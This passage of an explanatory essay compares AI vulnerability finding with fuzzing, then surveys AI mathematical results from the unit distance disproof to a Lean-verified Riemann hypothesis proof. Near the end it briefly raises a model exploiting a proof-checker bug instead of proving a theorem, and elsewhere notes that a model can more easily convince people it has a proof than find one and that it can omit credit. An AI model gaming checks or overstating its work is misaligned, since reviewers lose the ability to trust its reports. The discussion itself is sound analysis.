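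This dispute is mostly about how special Mythos is. AISLE's system also uses language models, so even if Fort is entirely right, his results don't suggest that a fuzzer could have done the same work.

### Understanding the code or trying many times

Many cheap attempts clearly help, as they do for AI in mathematics, but a fuzzer makes far more attempts than a language model. Automated tools ran FFmpeg's faulty line five million times without catching the flaw, while Mythos Preview found it in a search of several hundred runs across the whole project. In the comparison on OSS-Fuzz projects, each model had the same number of runs, and Mythos Preview caused more crashes and more severe ones than its predecessors. The number of attempts can't explain that difference, though Mythos Preview's runs may have been longer or more expensive.

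The models also find flaws that require some grasp of what code is for. Stenberg says AI tools can detect when code doesn't do what the comment beside it describes, or when it breaks the rules of a network protocol. Traditional analysers seldom make such comparisons unless someone has specified the rule.

The clearest cases are logic flaws, in which a program runs smoothly but does the wrong thing. If a login page lets someone in without a password, an ordinary fuzzer records a normal test because nothing crashes. Anthropic's published findings include a way around the login in Rocket.Chat, a messaging program, and a way to forge security certificates in wolfSSL, an encryption library. A fuzzer could search for flaws like these if an engineer first wrote a check for each rule, such as "nobody gets in without a password", but more computing power wouldn't supply the rules. The gap is the same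 kind as that between an English description and a planner's formal problem, and here too the model has a new ability compared with the older tool.

The case that AI systems reason in a new way is weaker for memory errors like FFmpeg's. An engineer who suspected the problem could have set a fuzzer to try frames with enormous numbers of pieces, and it would probably have found the flaw quickly. The model identified the possible flaw without that hint, but a skilled reviewer could also have done so with enough time and patience, so the model's advantage over that reviewer is mainly productivity.

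The models also do not seem to have discovered new kinds of flaw. Stenberg has seen AI tools find only new examples of familiar mistakes. Carlini and colleagues largely agree about their own results, but point out that most human experts also look for known types of flaw. The flaws the models found are original in the sense that nobody had reported them before.

Comparisons on well-tested software also favour the models, because years of fuzzing have left mostly the flaws that fuzzers miss. Mythos found no memory-safety vulnerabilities in curl in May, and its report attributed this partly to heavy fuzzing. Carlini and colleagues did not test a fuzzer and a model with the same budget on code that neither kind of tool had searched. The fuzzer might well find more flaws per dollar on such code.

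Fuzzers remain better for inexpensive, constant testing. They can run millions of tests on every new version of a program, and each crash comes with an input that lets a developer reproduce it. Their performance also doesn't depend on whether the software resembles a model's training text. Schneier and Lie expect models to do worse on unusual software, such as the code in medical devices and industrial machinery.

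The tools also work well together. Semgrep got better results when a language model examined suspicious places picked out by conventional software than when the model read whole files. Anthropic's researchers relied on AddressSanitizer, which has long been standard in fuzzing, to check which of the memory errors their model reported were real.

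## The disproof of the unit distance conjecture

The software flaws that models found were mostly new examples of familiar mistakes. A famous open problem in mathematics is a stronger test of whether a model can originate ideas, because many capable people have tried and failed to solve it. In May 2026, an OpenAI model solved one that had been open for 80 years.

### Computers in earlier proofs

Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved in 1976 that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions differ. They argued by contradiction, showing that the smallest map needing five colours, if one existed, would have to contain at least one of nearly 2,000 small arrangements of regions. A computer then took more than 1,000 hours to confirm that none of these arrangements could occur in such a map. This was automation in the narrow sense, because the computer checked the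 cases after Appel and Haken had supplied the strategy, the list and the argument that the list was complete.

EQP, the theorem prover that settled the Robbins conjecture in 1996, found more of the proof itself. The conjecture was that three particular equations are enough to define Boolean algebra, the algebra of "and", "or" and "not". EQP combined equations to derive new ones, without being given the steps, and after about eight days it reached the one it needed. But people had supplied the starting equations and the rules for combining them, and Steve Winker had already proved that a simpler condition would be enough, which gave the program an easier target. EQP could also work only within its formal language, so if the proof had required an idea from geometry, more computing time would not have helped.

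### Erdős's problem and the square grid

In 1946 the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly distance 1 apart. A row of points with unit spacing gives n − 1 pairs. A square grid with the same spacing gives about 2n, because most points have one neighbour to the right and one above.

The same grid gives many more unit distances if we count pairs that are a longer distance apart, such as √65, and then shrink the grid so that this distance becomes 1. By Pythagoras, moving a units across and b units up covers a distance of √65 if a² + b² = 65. Since 65 = 1 + 64 = 16 + 49, the two numbers can be 1 and 8 or 4 and 7. They can come in either order and each can be positive or negative, so there are 16 moves. In a grid of 100 by 100 points, these moves connect 72,144 pairs, compared with 19,800 pairs of immediate neighbours.

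The number 65 works well because of how it factorises in the Gaussian integers, which are the numbers a + bi where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. Each Gaussian integer corresponds to a point of the grid. The primes 5 and 13 are not prime in the Gaussian integers, because 5 = (2 + i)(2 − i) and 13 = (3 + 2i)(3 − 2i). The two factors in each product are conjugates, meaning they differ only in the sign of the i term. Choosing one factor from each pair and multiplying them gives a move of length √65. For example, (2 + i)(3 + 2i) = 4 + 7i, and (2 + i)(3 − 2i) = 8 − i. There are four ways to choose, and rotating each result by 0°, 90°, 180° and 270° gives all 16 moves.

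Every prime that is one more than a multiple of 4 splits in this way, so including another one doubles the number of moves. Multiplying 65 by 17 gives 1,105, which has 32 moves. But the moves also get longer, so including a prime p requires a grid with about p times as many points. The first doubling therefore multiplies the number of points by about 5, the second by about 13 and the tenth by about 89.

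Erdős showed that his construction gives about n^(1 + c/log log n) unit distances, for a constant c. Its advantage over a simple grid grows very slowly, because log log n grows without limit and the exponent therefore falls towards 1. He conjectured that no arrangement could do substantially better. More precisely, for any fixed exponent above 1, such as 1.01, the number of unit distances would be below n^1.01 for every large enough n. The best proven upper limit is much higher, at a constant times n^(4/3), and its exponent has not improved since 1984.

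### The model's construction

According to OpenAI (2026), the model was a general-purpose reasoning model that the company had not trained specifically for mathematics or set up to search through proof strategies. The company was testing it on a collection of Erdős's problems. OpenAI's *Planar Point Sets with Many Unit Distances* reprints the prompt, which an AI wrote. The prompt stated the conjecture precisely and asked for a proof or a disproof. An AI grading system rated the answer very likely correct before anyone at the company examined it. Nine outside mathematicians then published a shorter version of the proof with their comments in *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026).

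The model kept the idea of choosing one factor from each conjugate pair but replaced the Gaussian integers with larger number rings. One such ring contains all numbers of the form a + bi + c√3 + di√3, where a, b, c and d are whole numbers. Its degree is 4, because it takes four whole numbers to specify an element, while the Gaussian integers have degree 2. In a ring of high degree, one ordinary prime can split into many conjugate pairs, and each pair adds a choice between two factors.

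Suppose the prime 5 splits into ten conjugate pairs in a ring of degree 20. There are then 2^10 = 1,024 ways to choose one prime from each pair. In the best case, the arrangement needs roughly 5^10 points, or about ten million, so each doubling of the number of choices multiplies the number of points by 5. That factor would be the same if the degree were 200 or 2,000, because the construction never needs a larger prime. The number of neighbours per point can therefore grow as fast as a fixed power of n, the number of points. *A digestion of unit distance constructions* (2026), a post on Terence Tao's blog What's new, describes this as a reversal of Erdős's approach, which fixed the degree and used more and more primes. The model instead fixed the primes and let the degree grow.

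The best case is impossible because, with 1,024 neighbours for every 5^10 points, the number of unit distances would grow as n^1.43, above the proven limit of n^(4/3). Two effects remove most of the gain.

The first problem is that numbers in these rings may factorise in more than one way. A prime then splits into ideals, which are sets of numbers that behave like factors. These ideals come in pairs, and choosing one from each pair may not produce an actual number. But ideals fall into a limited number of classes, and the ratio of two ideals in the same class corresponds to a number. If there are a million choices and 1,000 classes, at least one class must contain at least 1,000 of the choices. The model took one ideal in such a class and divided every ideal in the class by it, which gave a number for each. It then divided each number by its conjugate, which always gives a number of size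 1.

The second loss depends on the discriminant, which measures how thinly the elements of the ring are spread. A large discriminant leaves fewer points in a given region and allows more classes. So the proof needs an infinite sequence of rings whose degree grows while the discriminant stays below a fixed number raised to the power of the degree. Evgeny Golod and Igor Shafarevich showed in 1964 how to construct such a sequence, called a tower. The chosen primes also have to split completely in every ring of the tower, and imposing this condition can make the tower finite.

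The model started its tower from ℓ ordinary primes. The logarithm of the losses, divided by the degree, is then at most a constant times ℓ log ℓ. The tower stays infinite even when roughly ℓ²/100 other primes have to split completely, and each of those primes doubles the number of choices many times over. Since ℓ² grows faster than ℓ log ℓ, the gain from these choices exceeds the losses once ℓ is large enough.

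The model then had to put the points in a plane. An element of a ring of degree 20 corresponds to a list of ten complex numbers, or a point in 20 dimensions. The model took a shifted copy of a suitably scaled ring, kept the points within a bounded region, and used only the first complex number in each list. No two points land in the same place. The special numbers have size 1 in all ten positions, so adding one moves a point by exactly 1 in the plane.

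For infinitely many n, this gives at least n^(1 + δ) unit distances, where δ is a fixed positive number. The model did not calculate δ. In the simplified version by Alon and colleagues, the exponent is about 1 + 6.24 × 10^−38, so the guaranteed number of unit distances doesn't reach 2n until n has about 5 × 10^36 digits. But the exponent doesn't approach 1 as n grows, so the conjecture is false.

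Those numbers also mean that a computer could never have written this counterexample down, so it could not have found it by trying arrangements of points. With a prover like EQP, someone would have had to decide that the problem was about number rings and supply the relevant theory in formal notation. Erdős had posed the problem and the prompt stated it exactly, but the model chose the branch of mathematics itself, and that choice was a large part of the formulation.

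### How much was already known

Most of the proof's components were already in the literature. Jordan Ellenberg and Akshay Venkatesh had used a similar argument about classes of ideals for a different purpose. Others had used Golod–Shafarevich towers to construct error-correcting codes and dense sphere packings. Farshid Hajir, Christian Maire and Ravi Ramakrishna had built towers in which infinitely many primes split completely, which is more than the model needed. Alon and colleagues identify letting the degree grow without limit as new to this problem.

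OpenAI's *Rewritten Chain of Thought for the Solution to the Unit Distance Problem* gives some idea of how the model reached the disproof. The model first tried arrangements based on high-dimensional cubes, on roots of unity (numbers with a power equal to 1) and on powers of (3 + 4i)/5, and worked out why each fell short of Erdős's grid. It then observed that the best arrangements can always use algebraic numbers, though possibly of enormous degree. It suggested that this degree was perhaps "not just an annoyance but a source of possible counterexamples", and that number fields, to which these rings belong, deserved "a closer look". Soon afterwards it noted that the extra dimensions might cancel the gain, but it continued because it had no quick theorem to rule the idea out.

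This document is a rewritten summary, and a chain of thought may not match the underlying computation. But the finished proof relies on the idea in that passage. Arul Shankar, one of the nine mathematicians, read the chain of thought and noticed that most of it consisted of attempts to build a counterexample, although most experts believed the conjecture.

Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems, explains why nobody had found the construction before. A good mathematician would have had to spend significant time on the problem, seriously try to disprove the conjecture, believe that other number fields were worth exploring, and know enough class field theory, the subject behind the towers, to recognise that suitable fields exist. One person seldom meets all these conditions. Noga Alon thinks it fair to say that every mathematician in combinatorial geometry had thought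 about the problem, but Shankar and Melanie Matchett Wood, both number theorists, had never heard of it.

Even someone with the right knowledge had a good reason to give up. Will Sawin points out that the natural way to generalise Erdős's grid is to fix one larger ring and include more and more primes. This gives the same bound as the Gaussian integers, whichever ring one picks, so there is no apparent reason to try a series of rings of higher and higher degree. The bound improves only when one stops adding primes and lets the degree grow instead.

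Jacob Tsimerman had actually looked for a counterexample among number fields, but only ones of bounded degree. Letting the degree increase occurred to him, but he considered it "a very scary dynamic" that often doesn't work out. One has to decide how large the primes and the region should be and how much splitting to demand, and it is hard to keep any intuition about how these choices interact. He suggests that AI systems may have an advantage because they can explore such territory for longer without being overwhelmed. (Tsimerman announced in July that he was joining OpenAI, as Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* reports, but he wrote this in May.)

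The approach was probably easier to find than these accounts suggest. On his blog What's new, Tao describes an intermediate construction, found later with Anthropic's Mythos, in which the degree and the number of primes grow together. It uses simple rings built from square roots and gives n^(1 + c/log log log n) unit distances, which is more than Erdős's grid gives but less than n raised to any fixed power above 1. Tao can easily imagine people or an AI finding that version first and then improving it with Golod–Shafarevich towers. Wood thinks that a group with the expertise of the nine would have found a counterexample if they had spent as long looking for one as the nine spent on the model's proof. But nobody had particular reason to assemble such a group.

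The disproof doesn't seem to have depended on one exceptional model. *Stellar Colosseum* (2026) describes a system of many cooperating agents, built on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, that worked on the problem without internet access. After 15 rounds of exploration, it produced a 22-page draft with the same central design as the original proof. The researchers ran it after OpenAI's announcement, when they already knew that the conjecture was false, so its draft is weaker evidence of discovery than the original proof.

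The view that models recombine what people have written fits this case fairly well, as long as "recombine" includes choosing components from distant fields, adapting them and proving that they work together. Mathematicians do much of their work that way. Shankar calls the proof very "human", though extremely ingenious. The model had an ability that EQP lacked, but it differed from a team of number theorists mostly in its greater breadth and persistence, and in its pursuit of an unpopular idea.

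Wood adds that we can't tell from a success like this how often AI systems' claimed proofs are wrong. It is often easier for a model to convince people that it has a proof than to find a correct one. In this case, Daniel Litt, whom OpenAI asked to examine the argument, soon convinced himself that it was right.

### Gowers's measure of difficulty

Timothy Gowers, who won the Fields Medal in 1998, at first misunderstood the news and thought that the model had proved the conjecture. He spent an evening wondering whether it might soon be all over for mathematicians, and was relieved to learn the next morning that it was a disproof. A proof would apparently have required a major new idea. He could imagine a computer finding a counterexample by trying many things and eventually getting lucky, though he doesn't say that this is what happened. (He returned to the subject of counterexamples in August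 2026.)

Gowers suggests comparing such achievements by how much help an expert would need to reconstruct the proof. The help would come from a hypothetical book of standard hints, each coded in 0s and 1s, with very short codes for common advice such as "look for a counterexample". If the coded hints have total length k and the expert then needs time t to finish the proof, the difficulty is roughly 2^k + t, because an expert without the hints could try all 2^k codes of that length.

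For example, suppose 10 bits of hints leave an expert with 500 steps of work. The difficulty is 1,024 + 500 = 1,524. If 12 bits would reduce the work to 100 steps, the total would be 4,096 + 100 = 4,196, so the shorter hints give the lower difficulty. A proof that needed at least 30 bits would have a difficulty of more than a billion, however little work remained.

The formula is only a first approximation. It leaves out the work of following up wrong hints. If the expert in the example had to spend 500 steps on each of the 1,024 codes, the total would be about 512,000 steps. Gowers acknowledges this and says one could adjust for it. He would also assign more bits to surprising hints. "Look for a counterexample" takes one bit if the alternative is "look for a proof", but it is worth 4 bits to someone who gives the conjecture only a 1 in 16 chance of being false. It had never occurred to Gowers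 himself to try to disprove the unit distance conjecture.

Gowers thinks that after that hint, an expert would need only a generic nudge to start generalising Erdős's grid to other number rings. Sawin suggested to him a further hint, to try fields of increasing degree while keeping the size of the prime ideals bounded, but doubted that this would reduce the rest to an exercise. Still, Gowers's impression is that the complete set of hints would be fairly short, because so many of the ideas were already in the literature. His hunch is that Larry Guth and Nets Katz's proof about a related Erdős problem, on the number of distinct distances between points, would need quite a bit more hinting.

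Gowers expects any mathematical advantage people still have over AI to be one of degree. He thinks we are unlikely to find something that mathematicians can do and current models can't do even in principle. We might find that people reach proofs with long hints more efficiently, but he says even this isn't obviously true. He also bets that progress won't plateau soon.

As he says, this is informed speculation, since nobody has measured k for any of these proofs. The measure also makes a quantitative answer almost inevitable, because it treats a missing insight as a longer search. Any difference between two mathematicians, or between a mathematician and a machine, then becomes a difference in the amount of searching. Turing's result about universal machines has a similar limitation as an argument that language models are nothing new. In practice, a mathematician missing 30 bits of hints could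 fail to find a proof in a whole career.

The measure is more useful for distinguishing this kind of search from what EQP or a fuzzer does. A fuzzer can test a bad input in a fraction of a second. Testing a bad hint in mathematics can require working out a construction in an unfamiliar field to see why it fails. Before language models, only people could do that across all of mathematics.

### What people added

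The model's proof was complete, but mathematicians soon simplified it. The proof needed many primes to split at once. Sawin noticed that a single prime was enough if one used high powers of its factors. The published version uses only the prime 101, with a tower built from the six primes from 3 to 17. The model also used rings whose degrees grow by factors of 3, apparently to avoid technical nuisances, but Alon and colleagues found factors of 2 a little easier to work with.

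They also traced the history of the ideas, parts of which Wood says the model's paper did not properly acknowledge. If a person had left out those references, mathematicians would assume the author had found the ideas independently. That assumption hardly applies to a model that is in some sense familiar with all the earlier work. *An AI math breakthrough sparks calls for new guardrails* (Hulick, 2026) lists credit for ideas among the norms of mathematics that the result challenges, along with checking proofs and keeping research open to everyone.

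In *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem*, Sawin (2026) sharpened every step and raised the exponent from barely above 1 to 1.014, the first large improvement. Among other changes, he relaxed the requirement that the chosen primes split completely, which made suitable towers much easier to find, and he used a smaller count of classes. His argument ends with a formula whose value depends on a few sets of primes, some whole numbers and one other parameter.

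Sawin had turned the question into one about choosing numbers, so older methods could help. Emmerich (2026), in *Optimizing Explicit Unit-Distance Lower-Bound Certificates*, used an evolutionary algorithm, which makes random changes to candidate solutions and keeps the best. It ran for less than ten minutes on an ordinary computer and increased the exponent to 1.0152. Emmerich says he is not a specialist in algebraic number theory, and with the problem in this form he didn't need to be.

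Larger sets of primes improved the exponent further. *Erdős unit distance exponent*, a web page that tracks the record, credits ChatGPT 5.5 Pro with finding the values that give an exponent of 1.0318. A contributor posted this result on 21 May, the day after OpenAI's announcement. Within another week, Eric Naslund, working partly with the same model, had combined several improvements to Sawin's argument and reached 1.0358. Emmerich mentions reports in June of exponents above 1.036. Sawin also showed that this general method cannot give an exponent above about 1.243, which is still below the upper limit of 4/3.

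## From counterexamples to theorems in mathematics

By August 2026, nearly all of the most famous mathematical results from AI systems were counterexamples, like the unit distance disproof, rather than proofs of general claims. Gowers (2026), in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?*, asked whether this showed a limit. If finding counterexamples mainly takes wide knowledge and many attempts, the models might be doing something narrower than what mathematicians do.

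### What Gowers thought the models lacked

Gowers wrote shortly after OpenAI announced solutions to ten problems. According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, nobody had made progress on the main question in any of them for at least a decade. One solution gave the first example of a non-sofic group. A group describes symmetries algebraically, and a non-sofic group is one that rearrangements of finite sets can't closely approximate.

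Another solved problem extends a party puzzle. Among any six people, there are always three who all know each other or three who are all strangers. If each pair can have one of three relationships instead of two, it takes 17 people to guarantee three who all have the same relationship with each other. OpenAI's model showed that the number of people needed grows faster than exponentially as the number of possible relationships rises. Gowers had not necessarily expected to see the problem solved in his lifetime.

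Some of the ten were ordinary theorems, such as a new upper limit on how densely spheres can pack in high dimensions. But Gowers thought the models' strongest theorems were mostly not as strong as their best counterexamples.

The term "counterexample" is surprisingly hard to define. Ivan Vinogradov proved that every odd number above some threshold is the sum of three primes. Formally, this is a claim that a threshold exists, but nobody would describe his proof as finding an example of one. Gowers uses "counterexample" for an object that disproves something mathematicians had good reason to believe. He would therefore call the non-sofic group an example rather than a counterexample, because few experts strongly believed that all groups were sofic.

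He doubts that the models have a special ability to show that things exist, because proving a theorem also involves looking for something, such as a stronger statement that makes an induction work. He suggests instead that the models can draw on a great deal of mathematics and work fast enough to try many approaches that fail. This suits some ways of finding an example, such as checking standard ones, or picking one at random and showing that it probably works.

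Other ways of finding an object with a required property need more judgement. A mathematician may begin by specifying almost nothing about the object, try to prove that it has the property, and specify more each time the proof gets stuck. This only works for someone who can tell whether the added detail is helping. Gowers calls this ability a "nose", and thought that the models did not quite have it yet. ChatGPT 5.6 Pro often suggested approaches that seemed much less promising to him once he had thought about them. It would also say that it had reduced his question to a narrower one. This sounded good at first, but after five such reductions there was no obvious progress.

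He gives two reasons why models might be slow to develop a sense of which ideas are promising. They learn from published proofs, which leave out the failed attempts. And a machine that can do a lot of searching has less need to abandon bad ideas early.

Both reasons seem weaker for models trained with reinforcement learning, which also learn from their own attempts. A model that uses up its limited tokens on dead ends gets no reward, so training somewhat favours abandoning unpromising approaches early. Gowers himself suggests penalising dead ends more directly.

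He also says that a proof as surprising to him as the 2016 solution of the cap-set problem would convince him that the models had cleared this hurdle. In the card game Set, each card has four features with three options each, which makes 81 cards. Three cards form a set if each feature is either the same on all three or different on all three. A player can lay out at most 20 cards without including a set, and the cap-set problem asks how this maximum grows as the cards gain more features. With 200 features, the best upper limit before 2016 was roughly one card in 200, and the new limit was less than one in a million. Gowers had never thought of trying anything like the method used in the proof, and other mathematicians rushed to find other uses for it.

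### The Jacobian counterexample

One of the counterexamples Gowers had in mind is small enough to check by hand. The Jacobian conjecture concerns polynomial maps, which turn a list of numbers into another list of the same length using only addition and multiplication. The Jacobian determinant measures how much such a map stretches volume near each point. If the determinant is never zero, the map is locally reversible, meaning that two inputs close together never give the same output. The conjecture was that every such map is also reversible everywhere.

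With one variable this is easy to prove. The determinant is the slope, and over the complex numbers a polynomial slope that varies must be zero somewhere. So the slope has to be constant, and the graph is a straight line. With more variables, the problem had been open for decades.

On 19 July 2026, during the football World Cup final, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had the company's model Claude Fable 5 working on the conjecture. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reports that another mathematician, Akhil Mathew, had suggested the problem. The model's work led to this map, which takes x, y and z to three new numbers:

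- (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
- y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
- 2x − 3x²y − x³z

The map has a Jacobian determinant of −2 everywhere, so it is locally reversible. But the points (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all go to (−1/4, 0, 0). For the second point, for example, the last formula gives 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0. The conjecture is therefore false in three or more dimensions but remains open in two. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) confirmed the result with the proof assistant Isabelle in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*.

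Nobody would expect to find this map by trying coefficients, as Terence Tao explained in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) on his blog What's new. Three polynomials of degree seven have only 360 coefficients to adjust in total. Their Jacobian determinant could have degree 18, so about 1,300 of the determinant's coefficients have to vanish to leave a constant.

Other mathematicians soon found a geometric reason why the map works, and Tao rewrote it in simpler terms. The cubic (t − 1)(t − 2)(t − 3) splits into a linear factor and a quadratic factor in three ways, depending on which root goes to the linear factor. So three different pairs of factors multiply to the same cubic. But if both factors change only slightly, the roots stay near 1, 2 and 3, and it is still clear which root belongs to the linear factor. Multiplication is therefore locally reversible, even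 though each typical output comes from three inputs.

Two obstacles remain. Doubling the linear factor and halving the quadratic one leaves their product unchanged, so Tao adds an equation that fixes the scale and also stops the factors from sharing a root. The pairs that satisfy this equation form a curved space, but the conjecture is about ordinary flat space. Requiring one particular coefficient of the cubic to equal 1 gives a space that still seems curved, but a polynomial change of variables flattens it exactly. Tao calls this a miracle and says he has no completely satisfactory geometric explanation for it.

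The counterexample fits part of Gowers's account, because its ingredients are familiar and their combination is surprising. But in his explanation, Tao starts from three properties that the map must have and works towards each separately, which is close to the method that Gowers thought gave people an advantage. Tao wrote the explanation after the discovery, so it can't show how Fable found the map, but it makes a blind search over coefficients very unlikely.

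### Counting the failures

A list of solved problems leaves out those the model failed to solve. OpenAI says the tokens needed to solve all ten of its August problems would have cost roughly $2,000. People then prepared the manuscripts with the model, which also wrote a version of each proof for the proof assistant Lean. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) pointed out that the company didn't say how many other problems it had spent money on without success.

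The First Proof challenge of February 2026 avoided this difficulty by fixing the problems beforehand. Its organisers took ten lemmas (smaller results that mathematicians prove on the way to a theorem) from their own unreleased papers. Anyone, including AI companies, then had a week to prove them. Five of OpenAI's proofs appeared to be correct, as did six from Google DeepMind's system Aletheia, though experts disagreed about one of the six.

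People gave the models varying amounts of help. eWeek's *OpenAI Just Solved 5 of 10 ‘Impossible’ Math Problems* reports that OpenAI supplied no proof strategies, but that experts reviewed the answers and asked the model to expand on some. The title is misleading, because the organisers had already proved all of these lemmas. Still, the models were very unlikely to have seen the proofs, so solving half the problems was good evidence that they could prove new statements as well as refute old ones.

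Progress after that was quick. In May, *A recent experience with ChatGPT 5.5 Pro* (Gowers, 2026) reported that the model had produced PhD-level research in about an hour with no serious mathematical input from Gowers. In August, he argued that if models were better than people at every part of mathematics, their speed would produce far more results. In October, OpenAI released more than 370 results at once. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarises reporting that most came from a single prompt.

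That looks like a flood of work, but its quality is uneven. In *This is normal bad work*, a guest post on Tao's blog, Huiberts (2026) says the release contains errors serious enough to warrant retraction and often fails to credit earlier ideas. In mid-November the mathematician Kevin Buzzard noted that nobody had yet run the standard checks on many of the Lean proofs.

### Navier–Stokes: a known method taken further

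The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to a fluid, treating it as continuous instead of as a collection of molecules. Since the 1930s, mathematicians had wanted to know whether the speed of a smooth three-dimensional flow can grow without limit in a finite time. In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute included this question among its seven Millennium Prize Problems and offered $1 million for solving each one.

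On 8 September, OpenAI announced a proof that a fluid's flow can break down. A fluid that starts at rest, pushed by a smooth force, can form a vortex that spirals inwards and stretches until it is long and thin. It speeds up without limit while its total energy stays finite.

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes a search managed by people. The company's researchers started groups of agents on all the open Millennium problems and some easier ones, and asked separate groups to prove or disprove that flows stay smooth. In 50 hours, about 100 agents showed that a fluid without viscosity can break down even with no outside force. The researchers took this as a sign that Navier–Stokes was the most promising problem, so they moved agents over from the others and gave them the new result. They also shared each group's most useful findings with the other groups.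 The successful group had about 10,000 agents, and the proof came 88 hours after the first agents started.

Another OpenAI model took 17 more hours to write and check the proof in Lean. Torres describes a later paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen showing that the Lean proof does not correspond to the written one. The Lean proof establishes the theorem, but it doesn't necessarily verify every step of the written argument.

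Experts gave much of the credit for the method to Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had developed a way to build a breakdown out of infinitely many layers. Tao (2026) explains that each step adds a small, rapidly varying disturbance to the existing flow. The slower motion amplifies the disturbance exponentially until it dominates the flow, just in time for the next step. Each layer needs only a smooth force, but the combined force was too rough to meet the terms of the prize. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, OpenAI relied heavily on Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's work, as did Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, who had used AI to solve related problems and announced their results 12 hours earlier. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the problem, called Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa the heroes of the story.

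Gowers would have predicted this result. It is another counterexample, refuting the claim that smooth flows always stay smooth, and it takes a known strategy further than its inventors had managed. People also did some of the pruning by choosing which problem to give the agents.

### The theorems of October and November

The claim about counterexamples did not hold for much longer. In October, OpenAI's models proved local smoothing, an inequality conjectured in 1991 that limits how sharply waves can focus over a period of time. They had a Lean version of the proof the next day. Local smoothing implies the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension. That conjecture concerns how little room a turning needle needs, and human mathematicians had settled the three-dimensional case only in 2025.

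In November, Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs that VP ≠ VNP, also with Lean versions. The statement compares two quantities calculated from a square table of numbers, the determinant and the permanent. For a table with rows a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. The two differ only in their signs, but there are fast ways to compute determinants of large tables, and nobody had found one for permanents. The theorem is that none exists, if "fast" means that the number of additions and multiplications grows no faster than some fixed power of the table's size. One of OpenAI's August results had shown only that a formula for the permanent of an n-by-n table needs on the order of n⁴/log n operations. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow called VP ≠ VNP the field's most important result of the year so far.

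Both results are theorems in Gowers's sense. Proving VP ≠ VNP, for example, requires ruling out every fast method, including those nobody has thought of.

The Riemann hypothesis concerns how evenly the prime numbers are spread. There are 37,607,912,018 primes below a trillion, and a standard formula overestimates this by only 38,263. Bernhard Riemann linked such errors to the points where the zeta function equals zero. All the zeros that matter lie in a strip of the complex plane, and he conjectured in 1859 that they lie exactly on its centre line. If so, the error never grows much faster than the square root of the number one counts up to, which for a trillion is a million.

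In August, Anthropic staff asked Claude to work on the Riemann hypothesis. Claude instead raised the share of zeros that mathematicians can prove are on the critical line, which Anthropic called an unintended by-product. Scientific American reports that Claude tried 650 ideas that failed and had 60 subordinate agents check its approaches, while people did little more than encourage it. The number theorist James Maynard saw no way for any of these approaches to prove the full hypothesis.

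Under the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, which is weaker than the Riemann hypothesis, every zero lies at least a fixed distance from the edge of the strip. An AI proof of it appeared by mid-October. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026), human experts have worked through the proof, and one mathematician called its implications "staggering".

On 20 November, Alpöge released a proof of the full hypothesis and of a more general version, which he found with Claude. He had guided the model through months of repeated work, but McBurnett (2026), in *After the heroes*, quotes him as saying that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line".

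The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean code. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes how volunteers checked it within a day. Experts had already examined the formal statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's main library. Dozens of people compiled the code, and two independent tools confirmed that it proves exactly that statement. Several proof checkers written in different programming languages then accepted the proof.

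One remaining worry was that a model might exploit a bug in a proof checker instead of proving the theorem. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) says he has never seen an agent try this unless somebody asked it to. He had nevertheless just built a checker with a proof that it cannot accept false proofs, and this checker accepted Alpöge's code.

Nobody can yet say how original the argument is. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio says it draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. After a first look, Tao also thought it used a great deal of existing theory. That fits Gowers's description of a model with very wide knowledge, but a proof that uses old tools can still contain a new idea.

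So Gowers's observation about counterexamples is out of date, as he expected. Whether AI has passed his cap-set test is harder to settle. The Navier–Stokes proof doesn't pass, because its method had well-known human authors. The quasi-Riemann proof may be a better candidate, since experts have understood it and think it has large consequences. For the Riemann hypothesis, nobody can apply the test until someone has extracted the main ideas from the code.

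### Proofs that few people can follow

Buzzard said of the Riemann hypothesis, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true." Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that a version of the proof in ordinary mathematical language would fill about 60,000 pages, most of which Alpöge thinks are unnecessary. Landymore also reports that Alpöge's earlier figure of more than 250,000 pages was a joke.

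In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, the philosophers De Toffoli and Duede argue that a proof has to be something people can share and understand, and that it should give them insight. By that standard, Alpöge's code isn't a proof, but oddly, the same chain of inferences will become one if someone explains the argument clearly in 2028. It seems simpler to say that the code proves the theorem and that mathematicians want more than proofs.

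Tao argues that the Navier–Stokes problem was valuable mainly for the ideas people would develop while solving it. Engineers can already simulate fluids well, so the answer would not have changed weather forecasting much. Five days before OpenAI's announcement, Tao (2026) warned that a mostly AI-generated solution could spoil the problem as a source of further advances. Huiberts adds that anyone who proves a theorem owes the field an explanation of which steps are new.

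But even an unexplained proof can be useful. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, notes that mathematicians have proved hundreds of results that assume the hypothesis is true. All of those results now hold unconditionally.

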